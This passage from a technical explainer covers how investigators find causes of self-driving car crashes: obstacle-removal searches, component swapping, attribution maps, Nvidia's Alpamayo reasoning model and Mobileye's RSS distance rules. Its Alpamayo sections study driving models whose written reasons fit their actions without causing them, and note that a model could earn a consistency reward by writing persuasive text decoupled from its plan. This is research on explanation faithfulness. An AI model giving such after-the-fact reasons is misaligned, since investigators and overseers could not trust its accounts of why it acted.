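For a set of obstacles *P*, *C*(*P*) is 1 if the original crash happens with only those obstacles present, and 0 if it doesn't. If *A* is the full set of obstacles, then *S* is a sufficient explanation when *C*(*S*) = 1 and no smaller set inside *S* meets that condition. *N* is a necessary explanation when *C*(*A* − *N*) = 0 and no smaller set inside *N* meets that condition.

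The first paper dealt only with sufficient explanations. The second, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026), adds necessary ones and shows why engineers need both. In its example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. If only obstacle 3 is removed, the car still crashes, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 changes the outcome, although those two obstacles alone could not cause the crash. An engineer who knew only the first sufficient explanation might remove obstacle 3 and expect the car to get through.

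Degree of responsibility measures each obstacle's part in the crash. It is one divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle, or zero if no necessary explanation contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 each score 1/2. Obstacle 6 scores 1 because removing the thing the car hit always prevents that particular crash. Obstacle 5 is in both sufficient explanations, so it would also score 1 unless another combination of obstacles could produce the same crash.

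The definitions also work for software faults, if engineers can switch each fault on and off. By the earlier estimates for Tempe, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more if Uber had removed only the one-second braking delay. Removing only the braking limits would have left the car 0.2 seconds to brake. With both removed, it might have stopped just in time. If so, the delay and the limits together are a necessary explanation, and each scores 1/2.

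In San Francisco, correcting either of the Cruise car's two errors should have kept it still after the impact, so each error is a necessary explanation by itself and has a responsibility score of 1. These equal scores don't support Exponent's ranking of the location error above the map error.

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are "sufficient" only in the sense that they cause the crash on a track with nothing else on it. Another obstacle might make the car swerve early and miss them. Yaacov and colleagues suggest that engineers keep a sufficient set in place and vary everything else to produce more examples of a rare failure. This is a good use of the set, as long as they run each new layout to check that the crash still happens.

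### The guided search

An exhaustive search for a sufficient explanation tries every combination of the obstacles the car detected. Six obstacles give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and fifteen give 32,768. Elimelech and colleagues therefore designed a search that first uses some runs to estimate which obstacles matter.

The program first picks random groups of obstacles, for example 200 groups, and runs the car once with each group removed from the original scene. If the crash changes, the program records the group. It then discards any recorded group that contains a smaller recorded one, and estimates each obstacle's responsibility as one divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that includes it.

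Next, the program starts from an empty track and puts the obstacles back in order of score until the original crash happens again. The restored obstacles are enough to cause the crash, but some may contribute nothing. In an optional last step, called minimisation, the program tries every combination of these obstacles and keeps the smallest one that still causes the crash.

The researchers tested this on 32 crashes, eight at each of four levels of difficulty. The table gives the median number of simulation runs and, in brackets, the median number of obstacles in the explanation.

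| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Guided, 100 samples, minimised | Guided, 200 samples, minimised | Guided, 200 samples, not minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 (2) | 137 (2) | 237 (2) | 205 (5) |
| 9 | 192 (2.5) | 177 (2.5) | 342 (2.5) | 206 (6) |
| 12 | 1,024 (3) | 621 (3) | 335 (3) | 207 (7) |
| 15 | 1,152 (3) | 1,261 (3) | 399 (3) | 207 (7.5) |

With six obstacles, the guided search isn't worth the effort. With 15 obstacles and 200 samples, it cuts the number of runs by about two-thirds and still finds explanations of the same size. With only 100 samples, it needs more runs than exhaustive search. The ranking is poorer, so the program puts more obstacles back before the crash returns, and each extra obstacle doubles the work of minimisation.

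The number of runs that exhaustive search needed varied widely around the median of 1,152. Exhaustive search always takes a power of two runs, so the median for eight crashes can only be the midpoint between 256 and 2,048. In half of the 15-obstacle crashes, therefore, the car had detected eight obstacles or fewer and exhaustive search finished within 256 runs. The guided search saves many runs when the car detected 11 or more obstacles, and few or none otherwise.

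King's College London's press release, *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026), claims that the guided search takes "orders of magnitude less computational effort". The closest result used 100 samples and no minimisation, and took 109 runs at 15 obstacles, about a tenth as many as exhaustive search. But the resulting explanations had a median of 9.5 obstacles instead of 3. For explanations of the minimum size, the guided search reduces the effort by a factor of just under three. The reduction should be greater in more crowded scenes, because the work of an exhaustive search doubles with every obstacle the car detects.

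The release also says that "now we know why they crash", which goes too far. Reducing 15 obstacles to three shows engineers where on the track to look, but it doesn't explain why the network steered into the last one.

### A second simulator and a rival method

Yaacov and colleagues changed the search so that it looked for necessary explanations, removing obstacles from the full scene in order of score. They tested it on 1,500 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles each, on 12 tracks in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more realistic driving simulator. The program could not remove the obstacle that the car hit, since that would prevent every crash without explaining it. They also made exhaustive search a stronger baseline by having it try small sets first and stop at the first success.

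The search guided by estimates of responsibility needed fewer runs than exhaustive search in every setting, but the savings depended heavily on the simulator. In LiteRacer it saved between 22% and 78% of the runs. In MetaDrive, which is more realistic, it saved between 5% and 28%. On a curved MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, it took 324 runs, compared with 340 for exhaustive search.

The researchers then used necessary explanations to find a repair, a layout close to the original in which the car avoids the failure. A third of their simulation runs went to finding explanations, and the rest went to moving only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared this with random changes to the layout and with a method called DeCaF.

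*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, which explains failures in systems modelled in Simulink, a common engineering tool. DeCaF runs many simulated tests and trains a statistical model to predict from a test's inputs whether the system will pass. It uses the model to find an input close to the failing one that should pass, then checks it in the simulator. It also turns its results into rules that engineers can read. For a cruise control system that must stay 50 metres behind the car ahead, one such rule is that the car ahead must not slow by more than 0.5 metres per second squared in the first five seconds. In its best configuration, DeCaF found a change to the inputs that made the test pass for an average of 82% of failures across three systems.

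In LiteRacer, the King's method and random search both found a repair every time, so success rate doesn't distinguish them there. In MetaDrive, with 100 runs on a straight track with 19 obstacles, the King's method succeeded in 70% of cases, random search in 30% and DeCaF in 25%. The King's repairs were also closer to the original scene in almost every setting, so they contained fewer changes unrelated to the crash.

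Random search did better than DeCaF in 13 of the 15 MetaDrive settings at 100 runs, which suggests that DeCaF was badly suited to the task. Nineteen obstacles have 38 coordinates, and a model can't learn much about 38 inputs from 100 examples. In their own evaluation, Ghazal and colleagues sometimes allowed 9,000 runs or more per requirement to generate training data. Random search is therefore the more informative comparison, and the King's method beat it in all 15 settings.

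### From the test track to the road

The obstacles in both King's studies stand still, so removing one leaves the others where they were. On a road, people react to each other. If an investigator removed the Nissan from the San Francisco crash, the pedestrian would not have landed in front of the Cruise car, and the simulator would have to model where she went instead. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) re-creates crashes in the simplest way, by having the other vehicle follow a fixed path whatever the self-driving car does. A human driver might brake or swerve, so a crash in such a simulation might not happen on a real road.

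Both studies also assume that only the layout can change the car's path, which isn't true in many simulators. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists reasons identical inputs can give different outcomes, including rounding in calculations, variation in the neural network's running time and delays in messages between programs. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), an earlier study found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA, a simulator widely used in research, were potentially unreliable in this way.

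Randomness would especially distort the responsibility scores. If the original crash recurred in only 90% of identical runs, removing an irrelevant obstacle would seem to prevent it one time in ten. A single such run would be enough to give that obstacle the top score of 1, because the search prioritizes the smallest groups. Engineers could run each layout ten times and compare the crash rates, but that would increase the number of runs from 399 to nearly 4,000.

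Another remedy is to ignore small effects. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) removed one object at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes to create a benchmark for attention scores, one source of attribution maps. Just listing the same objects in a different order slightly changed their driving model's plans, so they counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average.

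That threshold filters out most of the noise, but it may also hide differences that matter. In Santa Monica, for example, by the earlier estimate, the Waymo car would have stopped short of the girl if it had approached about half a metre per second slower. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's test would also miss cases where two road users each give the car enough reason to stop, because it removes only one object at a time.

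Real driving software also keeps information from earlier moments, such as the tracks of nearby road users, whereas the King's experiments start every run from the same state. A replay of the Tempe crash that began two seconds before impact would need to load the history Uber's software still held for Herzberg at that point, or it would start with a different prediction. It would also need the exact software version that was running in the crash. Waymo's August 2025 update changed how its cars behaved around school buses, so a replay on the previous release could have shown a car that waited correctly.

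Even with the right software, the answer can depend on the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows one lane-keeping system driving the same road in three simulators. The car reached its destination in all three but drove differently in each, and two of the runs counted as failures. An investigator could easily check whether a simulator reproduces the original crash, but a simulator that does can still be wrong about the run with an obstacle missing, for which there is no recording. Agreement between several simulators would help, and so would staging a few of the altered scenes on a test track, as Fremont and colleagues did with their robotic pedestrian.

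Some crashes involve too few objects for this method, which needs a scene where several things might have contributed. In Tempe, Herzberg was the only road user in the car's way, so removing objects could establish only that the car would not have hit her if she had not been there. The method might be more useful in Santa Monica, where an investigator could remove the large SUV from the queue and find out whether the car would have detected the girl earlier and stopped.

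### Swapping components and learning from data

Engineers need to change the software's intermediate results, not the scene, to find out which part of the software was at fault. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) does this for modular systems. A simulator already has the true position and movement of everything in the scene, so it can replace the output of perception, prediction or localisation with the correct output. It can also replace control by moving the car exactly as planned.

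The King's College London program first supplies ideal versions of every stage except planning. If the car still crashes, the planner is at fault. If it doesn't, the program replaces the other stages one at a time to find which replacement prevents the crash. It then searches that stage's messages for the last one at which switching to correct output would still have prevented the crash. On a set of real bugs from open-source driving software, it identified the right component every time.

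Wan and colleagues use Tempe to illustrate the questions their method is meant to answer, such as what would have happened if perception had labelled Herzberg correctly. This is much closer to what the NTSB needed than a list of obstacles. But the program tests components one at a time, so it has the arsonists' problem. If perception and prediction had each made an error big enough to cause the crash, no single replacement would prevent it and the program would find no cause. The King's definitions could handle this case, because a necessary explanation can contain two components.

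Other researchers learn a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, from many recorded or simulated drives. Elimelech and colleagues point out that such models describe general causes and effects and are mainly useful for prediction. A graph might show that wet roads lengthen stopping distances across a whole fleet, but that is little help in judging whether the wet road mattered in one particular crash. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023) adds that learning from observation requires plenty of data and relationships that stay the same over time. In a fleet that gets regular software updates, those relationships may change.

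A learned model can still explain a single event if it includes the chance factors that affected it. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes a method that estimates those factors from the recorded failure, changes one part of the system, and simulates what would have followed under the same conditions. It handles randomness and change over time better than the King's model. But it considers only one root cause at a time, partly to save computation and partly on the grounds that several causes rarely occur at the same time. That second reason doesn't apply to Uber's delay and braking limits, which were permanent features of its software and so were both present in every emergency.

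An explanation drawn from a learned model may describe the model instead of the car. In *A Framework for Explaining Accident Scenarios for Self-Driving Cars*, Wahbi, Mansy and colleagues trained a classifier on tables of simulated crashes and used it to look for the smallest change that would turn a crash into a safe run. One suggestion was to repair the brakes and shorten the range of the obstacle detector from 60 to 33. Working brakes would plainly help, but it is hard to see how a shorter range could. DeCaF guards against such errors by running every suggested change through the simulator to check whether it works as a whole. Its developers then undo the changes to one input at a time to find out which were needed.

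All of these tests require either a simulation or a large set of earlier drives, but a company with a fault report may have only the recording of one incident. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a method for heavy-vehicle software that works from such a recording without re-running anything. It produces a ranked list of possible causes, which engineers still have to test.

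## Asking the driving model for its reasons: attention maps and Nvidia's Alpamayo

Wan and colleagues' method of swapping in correct outputs doesn't work on an end-to-end system, because it has no separate components. Investigators can instead estimate which parts of the camera image influenced the network, or read the reasons that some newer models write as they drive. Atakishiyev and colleagues call explanations "post-hoc" if they are made from outside the network and "intrinsic" if they are built into its design.

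### Dividing the credit for braking

An attribution map estimates how much each input influenced a network's output. The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a very small change in each input. If a network calculated braking as 3 times the brightness of one pixel plus 0.5 times the brightness of another, its gradient would be (3, 0.5), and the braking would be six times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second. In a real network the gradient differs from image to image. A computer calculates it by working backwards from the output through the layers, then colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

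An investigator can use such a map to decide what to test. If the brightest area covers the brake lights of the vehicle in front and not the pedestrian, the next step is to delete the brake lights from the image and run the network again. But a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a pedestrian has already pushed the braking to its maximum, making a few of her pixels slightly darker has no effect. She then appears dark on the map, even though she was the reason the car braked.

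Shapley values measure the effect of larger changes. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. To apply them to a network, an engineer adds features to a scene one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

An example scene contains a pedestrian, a crosswalk, and the brake lights of the vehicle in front. Running the network on edited images shows that, without the crosswalk, the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared for the pedestrian, the brake lights, or both. The crosswalk alone causes no braking, and adding it to the brake lights leaves the braking at 4. Adding it to the pedestrian raises the braking to 6, with or without the brake lights.

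| Order in which the engineer adds the features | Pedestrian | Brake lights | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, brake lights, crosswalk | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pedestrian, crosswalk, brake lights | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Brake lights, pedestrian, crosswalk | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Brake lights, crosswalk, pedestrian | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Crosswalk, pedestrian, brake lights | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Crosswalk, brake lights, pedestrian | 2 | 4 | 0 |
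| **Average (Shapley value)** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

The averages add up to 6, the braking in the full scene. Removing only the brake lights from that scene would change nothing, but they still score 2 because they would have made the car brake if the pedestrian had not been there. Shapley values can therefore give credit to both arsonists where the but-for test gives it to neither. However, a Shapley value doesn't predict the result of any one experiment. The pedestrian's value is 3, but removing her from the full scene reduces the braking by 2, and an investigator needs that second figure to work out what would have happened without her.

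The engineer also has to choose the features and what replaces them in the image. If a grey patch of the same shape replaces a pedestrian, the network may react to the patch itself, since such patches don't normally appear on roads.

### A test that some maps failed

A map that outlines a pedestrian doesn't necessarily show what the network learned, because a simple edge detector would outline her too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's numerical settings with random ones, either all together or layer by layer, and comparing the maps from before and after. Randomising the settings erases what the network learned in training, so if a method still draws much the same map, the map can't be showing what was learned.

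Some methods did this. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) includes maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards from the output. In these maps, the shape of a bird is still visible after several blocks of layers are randomised.

Later researchers narrowed the criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified, including one based on Shapley values, responded to the randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result depends on the task. In tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, two methods highlighted that object and passed.

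Researchers still use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to networks that locate and label objects, which are similar to a car's perception stage, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image classifier. Passing the test shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but it doesn't show that the highlighted pixels made the car brake.

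Many recent driving models use attention, a mechanism that weights each piece of input as the network computes each piece of output. These weights provide another kind of map. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) measured attention in a model that writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. During planning, 19% of the final layer's attention went to the written reasoning, 27% to text describing the car's speed, past movement and route, and less than 2% to the camera images.

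Attention shows where a network draws information from, but that information may have little effect on the result, so a share of 19% suggests but doesn't prove that the reasoning mattered. When the researchers replaced the decision in a closely related model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the model's driving scores fell by only about 0.2 points out of 100.

### How Alpamayo learned to give reasons

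Alpamayo is a family of driving models from the chip company Nvidia. These vision-language-action models take in camera images, write text and plan a movement. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first version that writes reasons. The model takes in two seconds of video and the car's recent motion, then writes a short reason, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". A separate decoder then refines random noise into a path for about the next six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the reason.

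To train the model, Nvidia needed recordings of human driving with reasons attached, so it had annotators infer the reasons from video. Each video had a reference moment, usually about half a second before the driver began to brake, steer or otherwise change course. Annotators first watched only the two seconds before that moment and listed what might affect the decision, such as a red light or a stopped truck. Then they watched the next six seconds, picked the driver's decision from a fixed list, and wrote a reason that cited only things they had already listed. Without this order, an annotator might attribute braking to a pedestrian who became visible only after the braking began.

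Human-verified examples make up only about a tenth of the dataset, which has 700,000 video segments. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the other examples in similar steps. Nvidia also used GPT-5 to grade the reasons by answering true-or-false questions about them. Its grades agreed with human grades 92% of the time, which somewhat eases the concern that a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

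Imitating these examples did not make the model's paths match its reasons. At one stop sign, the model wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but planned a path that stopped halfway and never started again. Nvidia therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs and training favours those with the highest rewards.

One reward came from another AI model, which graded each reason from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. A consistency reward used fixed rules to check whether the reason matched the planned path. A program translated the path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with what the reason said the car should do. The reward was 1 if both speed and steering matched, and 0 otherwise. Nvidia also rewarded paths that were smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's. *Cognitive Dual-Process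 Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) describes another driving model trained with a rule-based consistency reward.

Nvidia tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model. A close encounter is a case where the planned path came too near another road user.

| Training | Score for reasons (0 to 5) | Agreement between reason and action | Average distance from the human driver's path | Close encounters |
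|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for good reasons and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With rewards for good reasons, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

For an investigator, the most important result is that agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when Nvidia rewarded only good reasons. The model wrote much better reasons, but they became a worse guide to what the car planned to do. The consistency reward raised agreement to 0.85, but the reason and the path still disagreed in about one case in seven, even though the model had been trained to pass this kind of check.

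Training on reasons also improved the driving. On difficult scenes, the error of the model's best path out of six fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. The improvement doesn't prove that the written reason guides each path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason, points out that a faster model may keep the gains from such training even if its reasoning is no longer faithful.

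### Fitting the scene, fitting the action and producing it

A driving model might slow the car and list a pedestrian as the reason. That reason fits the scene if there is a pedestrian ahead for whom the car should slow down. It fits the action if the planned path does slow the car. It produced the action only if a different reason would have led to a different path.

Nvidia's grader checks mainly whether a reason fits the scene, and its consistency reward checks whether the reason fits the action. A reason could pass both checks even if the network was responding to something else, such as the brake lights of the vehicle in front. This is possible because Alpamayo's path decoder has access to the images, the car's past motion and the prompt as well as the written reason, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains. The decoder can plan a path from the images without using the text.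 According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, some other driving models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text.

To test whether the written reason influences the planned path, researchers can keep the images fixed, replace the reason with a different one, and have the model plan again. Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they also try a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtract its effect. To test whether something the reason mentions, such as a pedestrian, influenced the path, they can remove it from the images and check whether the reason and the path both change.

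### What happened when researchers changed the reasons

Song and colleagues trained their own models on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives. In simulation, a model that wrote out its reasoning scored 92.4 out of 100. One trained to plan without reasoning scored 92.6, and one with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.5. Removing the text about the car's speed, past movement and route reduced the reasoning model's score to 79.2. The researchers conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan.

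The blind model's score is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. A model that scores 92.5 without seeing the road can handle most of the test by continuing the car's current movement for three seconds, so the test can't show whether reasoning helps in harder scenes. The test may also miss changes in the path, which could be why swapping the written decision changed the score so little.

In a more convincing experiment, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded past movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but did not change the images. In every case they inspected, the model wrote reasoning that matched the images but planned a manoeuvre in the opposite direction, following the false history. They had already trained this model with reinforcement learning, but had rewarded accurate paths and correctly formatted reasoning, not agreement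 between the two.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four released models, including two versions of Alpamayo. They deleted each model's reason or changed the decision in it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". The table shows the average shift in the path, in metres, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. The last column shows the shift when they blanked the cameras, which they used for comparison.

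| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten by a language model | Decision negated with a fixed template | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

For ORION and AutoVLA, having some text mattered more than its content. Only Alpamayo-1.5's path clearly responded to all three changes of meaning, but deleting its reason altogether had almost no effect. The arsonists' problem may again explain this. The images may be enough to produce the original path without any reason, while a false reason can still change the path. If so, the experiment shows that a reason can influence Alpamayo-1.5, but not that the original reason did.

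Manalu and colleagues call the link between reason and action weak because the largest shift for Alpamayo-1.5 was only 19% of the shift from blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, since a car without its cameras has lost almost everything it needs, whereas moving from one side of a lane to the other might take only a metre. Comparing each shift with the distance that the new instruction called for would be more informative.

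The Alpamayo-R1 they tested was not trained with reinforcement learning, unlike Alpamayo-1.5 and the models in Nvidia's own experiment. They report that Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share the same architecture. Alpamayo-1.5's stronger response is therefore some evidence that reinforcement learning can make a path depend more on the stated reason.

They also checked whether unedited reasons matched the paths. In 155 scenes, the reason Alpamayo-1.5 generated included a move to the left or right. The path ended on that side in 71 of them, about what a coin toss would give. The reasons probably match the paths more often than this, because a car that nudges right to pass a truck may be back in the middle of its lane when the path ends.

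AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes from the same set of drives, but rewriting its decision moved the path by only 0.26 metres on average. Its reasons usually fit its actions but had little effect on them. The navigation instructions it receives may explain the match, since an instruction to turn left could lead the model both to write "left" and to plan a left turn.

For the scene test, the researchers used image-editing software to remove the object mentioned in each reason, along with its shadow and reflections. The new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that they were based on the images. But the planned path did not always change to match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave a stopped truck as its reason to nudge right. With the truck removed, it generated a reason to nudge left for a different vehicle, but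 planned nearly the same path. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no effect when they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons. But they tested only one scene, while Manalu and colleagues used 349 driving events, so the larger experiment deserves more weight.

### Reasons written before and after a crash

The best argument for recording reasons while the car drives is that they are written before anyone knows what will happen. Alpamayo generates its reason before it plans the path, and a log can store the text with the time. Cruise's staff, by contrast, explained the San Francisco crash when they already knew how it might harm the company. The path decoder also had access to the recorded reason, so that reason could have influenced the path, unlike an explanation written the next day. Engineers can also compare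 thousands of recorded reasons with what the cars did on ordinary drives, to learn how far to trust the reasons before a crash happens.

In Santa Monica, such a record might have shown whether the car was allowing for the queue of vehicles before the girl ran out. If the record gave the queue as a reason for slowing, investigators would have had a specific claim to test. If it didn't, they could have concluded less, because Nvidia's training examples mention only things that affected the driver's decision.

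Questioning the model afterwards seems less promising. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models causal questions about driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The models' scores had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their planned paths. Alpamayo-1.5 planned the fourth most accurate paths but answered only 37% of the questions correctly, while guessing would be expected to get 46%. Part of that shortfall may come from answers that were marked wrong because the researchers' program couldn't read them. Still, a model that plans well may give poor answers about why a car should act as it does.

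The main objection to recorded reasons is that they may be rationalisations too. Alpamayo learned from explanations that annotators and other AI models wrote after seeing what the driver did, so it learned to give reasons an observer would find convincing. The consistency reward doesn't solve this problem, because the model can earn it by writing text that predicts the path better, without making the path depend on the text. That would make the log more persuasive but no more accurate about why the car took that path.

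Because of this objection, investigators shouldn't accept a recorded reason as the cause without testing it. The record is still useful, because the reason is free of hindsight and specific enough to test. The test requires the original images and motion data, the written reason, the exact software version and the random noise from which the decoder started. Investigators could then rerun the model twice, once with the reason reversed and once with the pedestrian it mentions removed. If the path changes only when the pedestrian is removed, she affected the plan but the words probably didn't. If neither edit changes the path, the stated reason is probably not the explanation, unless something else in the scene was also enough to produce the same path.

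Models that describe a crash from video alone can't support a test of this kind, because the footage contains no record of what the car computed. From a video of the Tempe crash, such a model might wrongly conclude that the car never detected Elaine Herzberg. A general vision-language model can still give investigators a useful account of who moved where in dashcam footage, which could save time with a large collection of recordings.

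## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: proved rules for keeping a distance

The reason a driving model writes for its action concerns a single decision, even if that reason survives testing. To rule out a whole class of bad decisions before a car goes into service, engineers first need an exact definition of careful driving. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

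Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) because they thought test driving could never show whether a car was safe enough. They wanted no more than one death per billion hours of driving, which they put at a thousandth of the human rate. They estimated that demonstrating this rate would take 30 billion miles of driving. They didn't trust simulation as a substitute either, because a simulator that accurately predicts one planner's crashes may fail on a new planner whose odd behaviour confuses human drivers.

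They also accepted that no car can guarantee that it will avoid every crash. A car on a motorway with others ahead, behind and on both sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. They therefore aimed to guarantee that a self-driving car never causes a crash. Their idea of fault comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS expresses that duty as five rules. A driver must not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, must take care where the view is limited, and must avoid a crash whenever doing so wouldn't cause another one.

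### Deriving the safe distance

The rule against hitting someone from behind has the simplest mathematics. It applies when one car follows another in a single lane, and the calculation uses six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time, the longest the rear car takes to start braking | 0.5 s |
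| *a* | The most the rear car accelerates during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | The least the rear car brakes after the response time | 4 or 6 m/s² |
| b_max | The hardest the front car brakes | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up. During the response time the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·*a*·ρ² metres and reaches a speed of v_r + *a*·ρ. It then needs another (v_r + *a*·ρ)²/(2·b_min) metres to stop. The front car stops in v_f²/(2·b_max) metres. The gap has to make up the difference:

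d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·*a*·ρ² + (v_r + *a*·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)).

The "max" covers the case where the front car is so much faster that the rest of the expression is negative.

The proof compares the two cars' stopping points, so it must also rule out a collision while both are still moving. It does this by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max, which means the front car loses speed more quickly than the rear car. The gap grows while the rear car is slower. Once the rear car is as fast as the front car, it stays at least as fast until both have stopped, so the gap only shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars are at rest. If the rear car braked harder than the front one, they could come closest somewhere in between, and the formula could give too short a distance.

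With the example values and b_min at 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

With b_min at 6, the third term falls to 36.75 and the distance to 22 metres. At 20 metres per second, or 45 mph, a car covers the first gap in about two seconds and the second in about 1.1 seconds. The cars and the road may be the same in both calculations, even though the rear car is committed to braking harder in the second.

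### The proper response and the induction

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate by more than *a*. After that, it must brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must not start moving. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

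The proof that a car following this rule never hits the one in front works by induction, in which each step sets up the next. If the car sets off with a safe gap, it can't hit the front car while the gap stays safe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still as long as the worst case requires, so a car that responds properly avoids a collision until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it waits for a safe gap before moving. In both cases the argument then repeats from a safe gap, so the proof covers a journey of any length, although the car only ever has to check its current speed, the other car's speed and the gap.

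When there are several other vehicles, the car works out the limit on its acceleration with respect to each of them and stays within the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this simple method depends on how they chose the rules. If RSS also required a driver to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the driver might have to accelerate for one car and brake for another.

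A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. Two cars on the same road are in a dangerous situation only if both distances are too short, and the proper response depends on which became too short last. A driver who drifts towards a car in the next lane has to stop drifting. If that driver doesn't, the other driver must brake or swerve, provided this doesn't break a duty to anyone else.

### Blameless is not the same as safe

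Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they did not respond properly to the danger that preceded it. The main theorem, which follows almost directly, is that there are no crashes if every road user always responds properly. A single car that always responds properly among ordinary drivers may still be in crashes, but by the model's definition it will not be responsible for them.

That definition sometimes gives odd results. The Volvo in the Tempe crash could brake at about 9 metres per second squared. If the driver in front braked that hard for a child, the front car would stop in 2.8 metres less than the example allows for, and a rear car that had kept exactly 40.4 metres could hit it at almost 5 metres per second. Under RSS, the front driver would be responsible for the crash because they exceeded b_max. A court might well disagree, since most drivers would expect the car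 behind to leave enough room for an emergency stop.

The definitions also do not clearly require a driver to make an unavoidable crash less severe. If someone enters the road too close to a driver with right of way, that driver may "drive normally" unless a manoeuvre would avoid the collision altogether. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) reports that German law, by contrast, has required highly automated cars since 2021 to have a system designed both to avoid and to reduce damage. Uber's software in 2018 treated an unavoidable crash much as these definitions would permit, and the NTSB criticised it for that.

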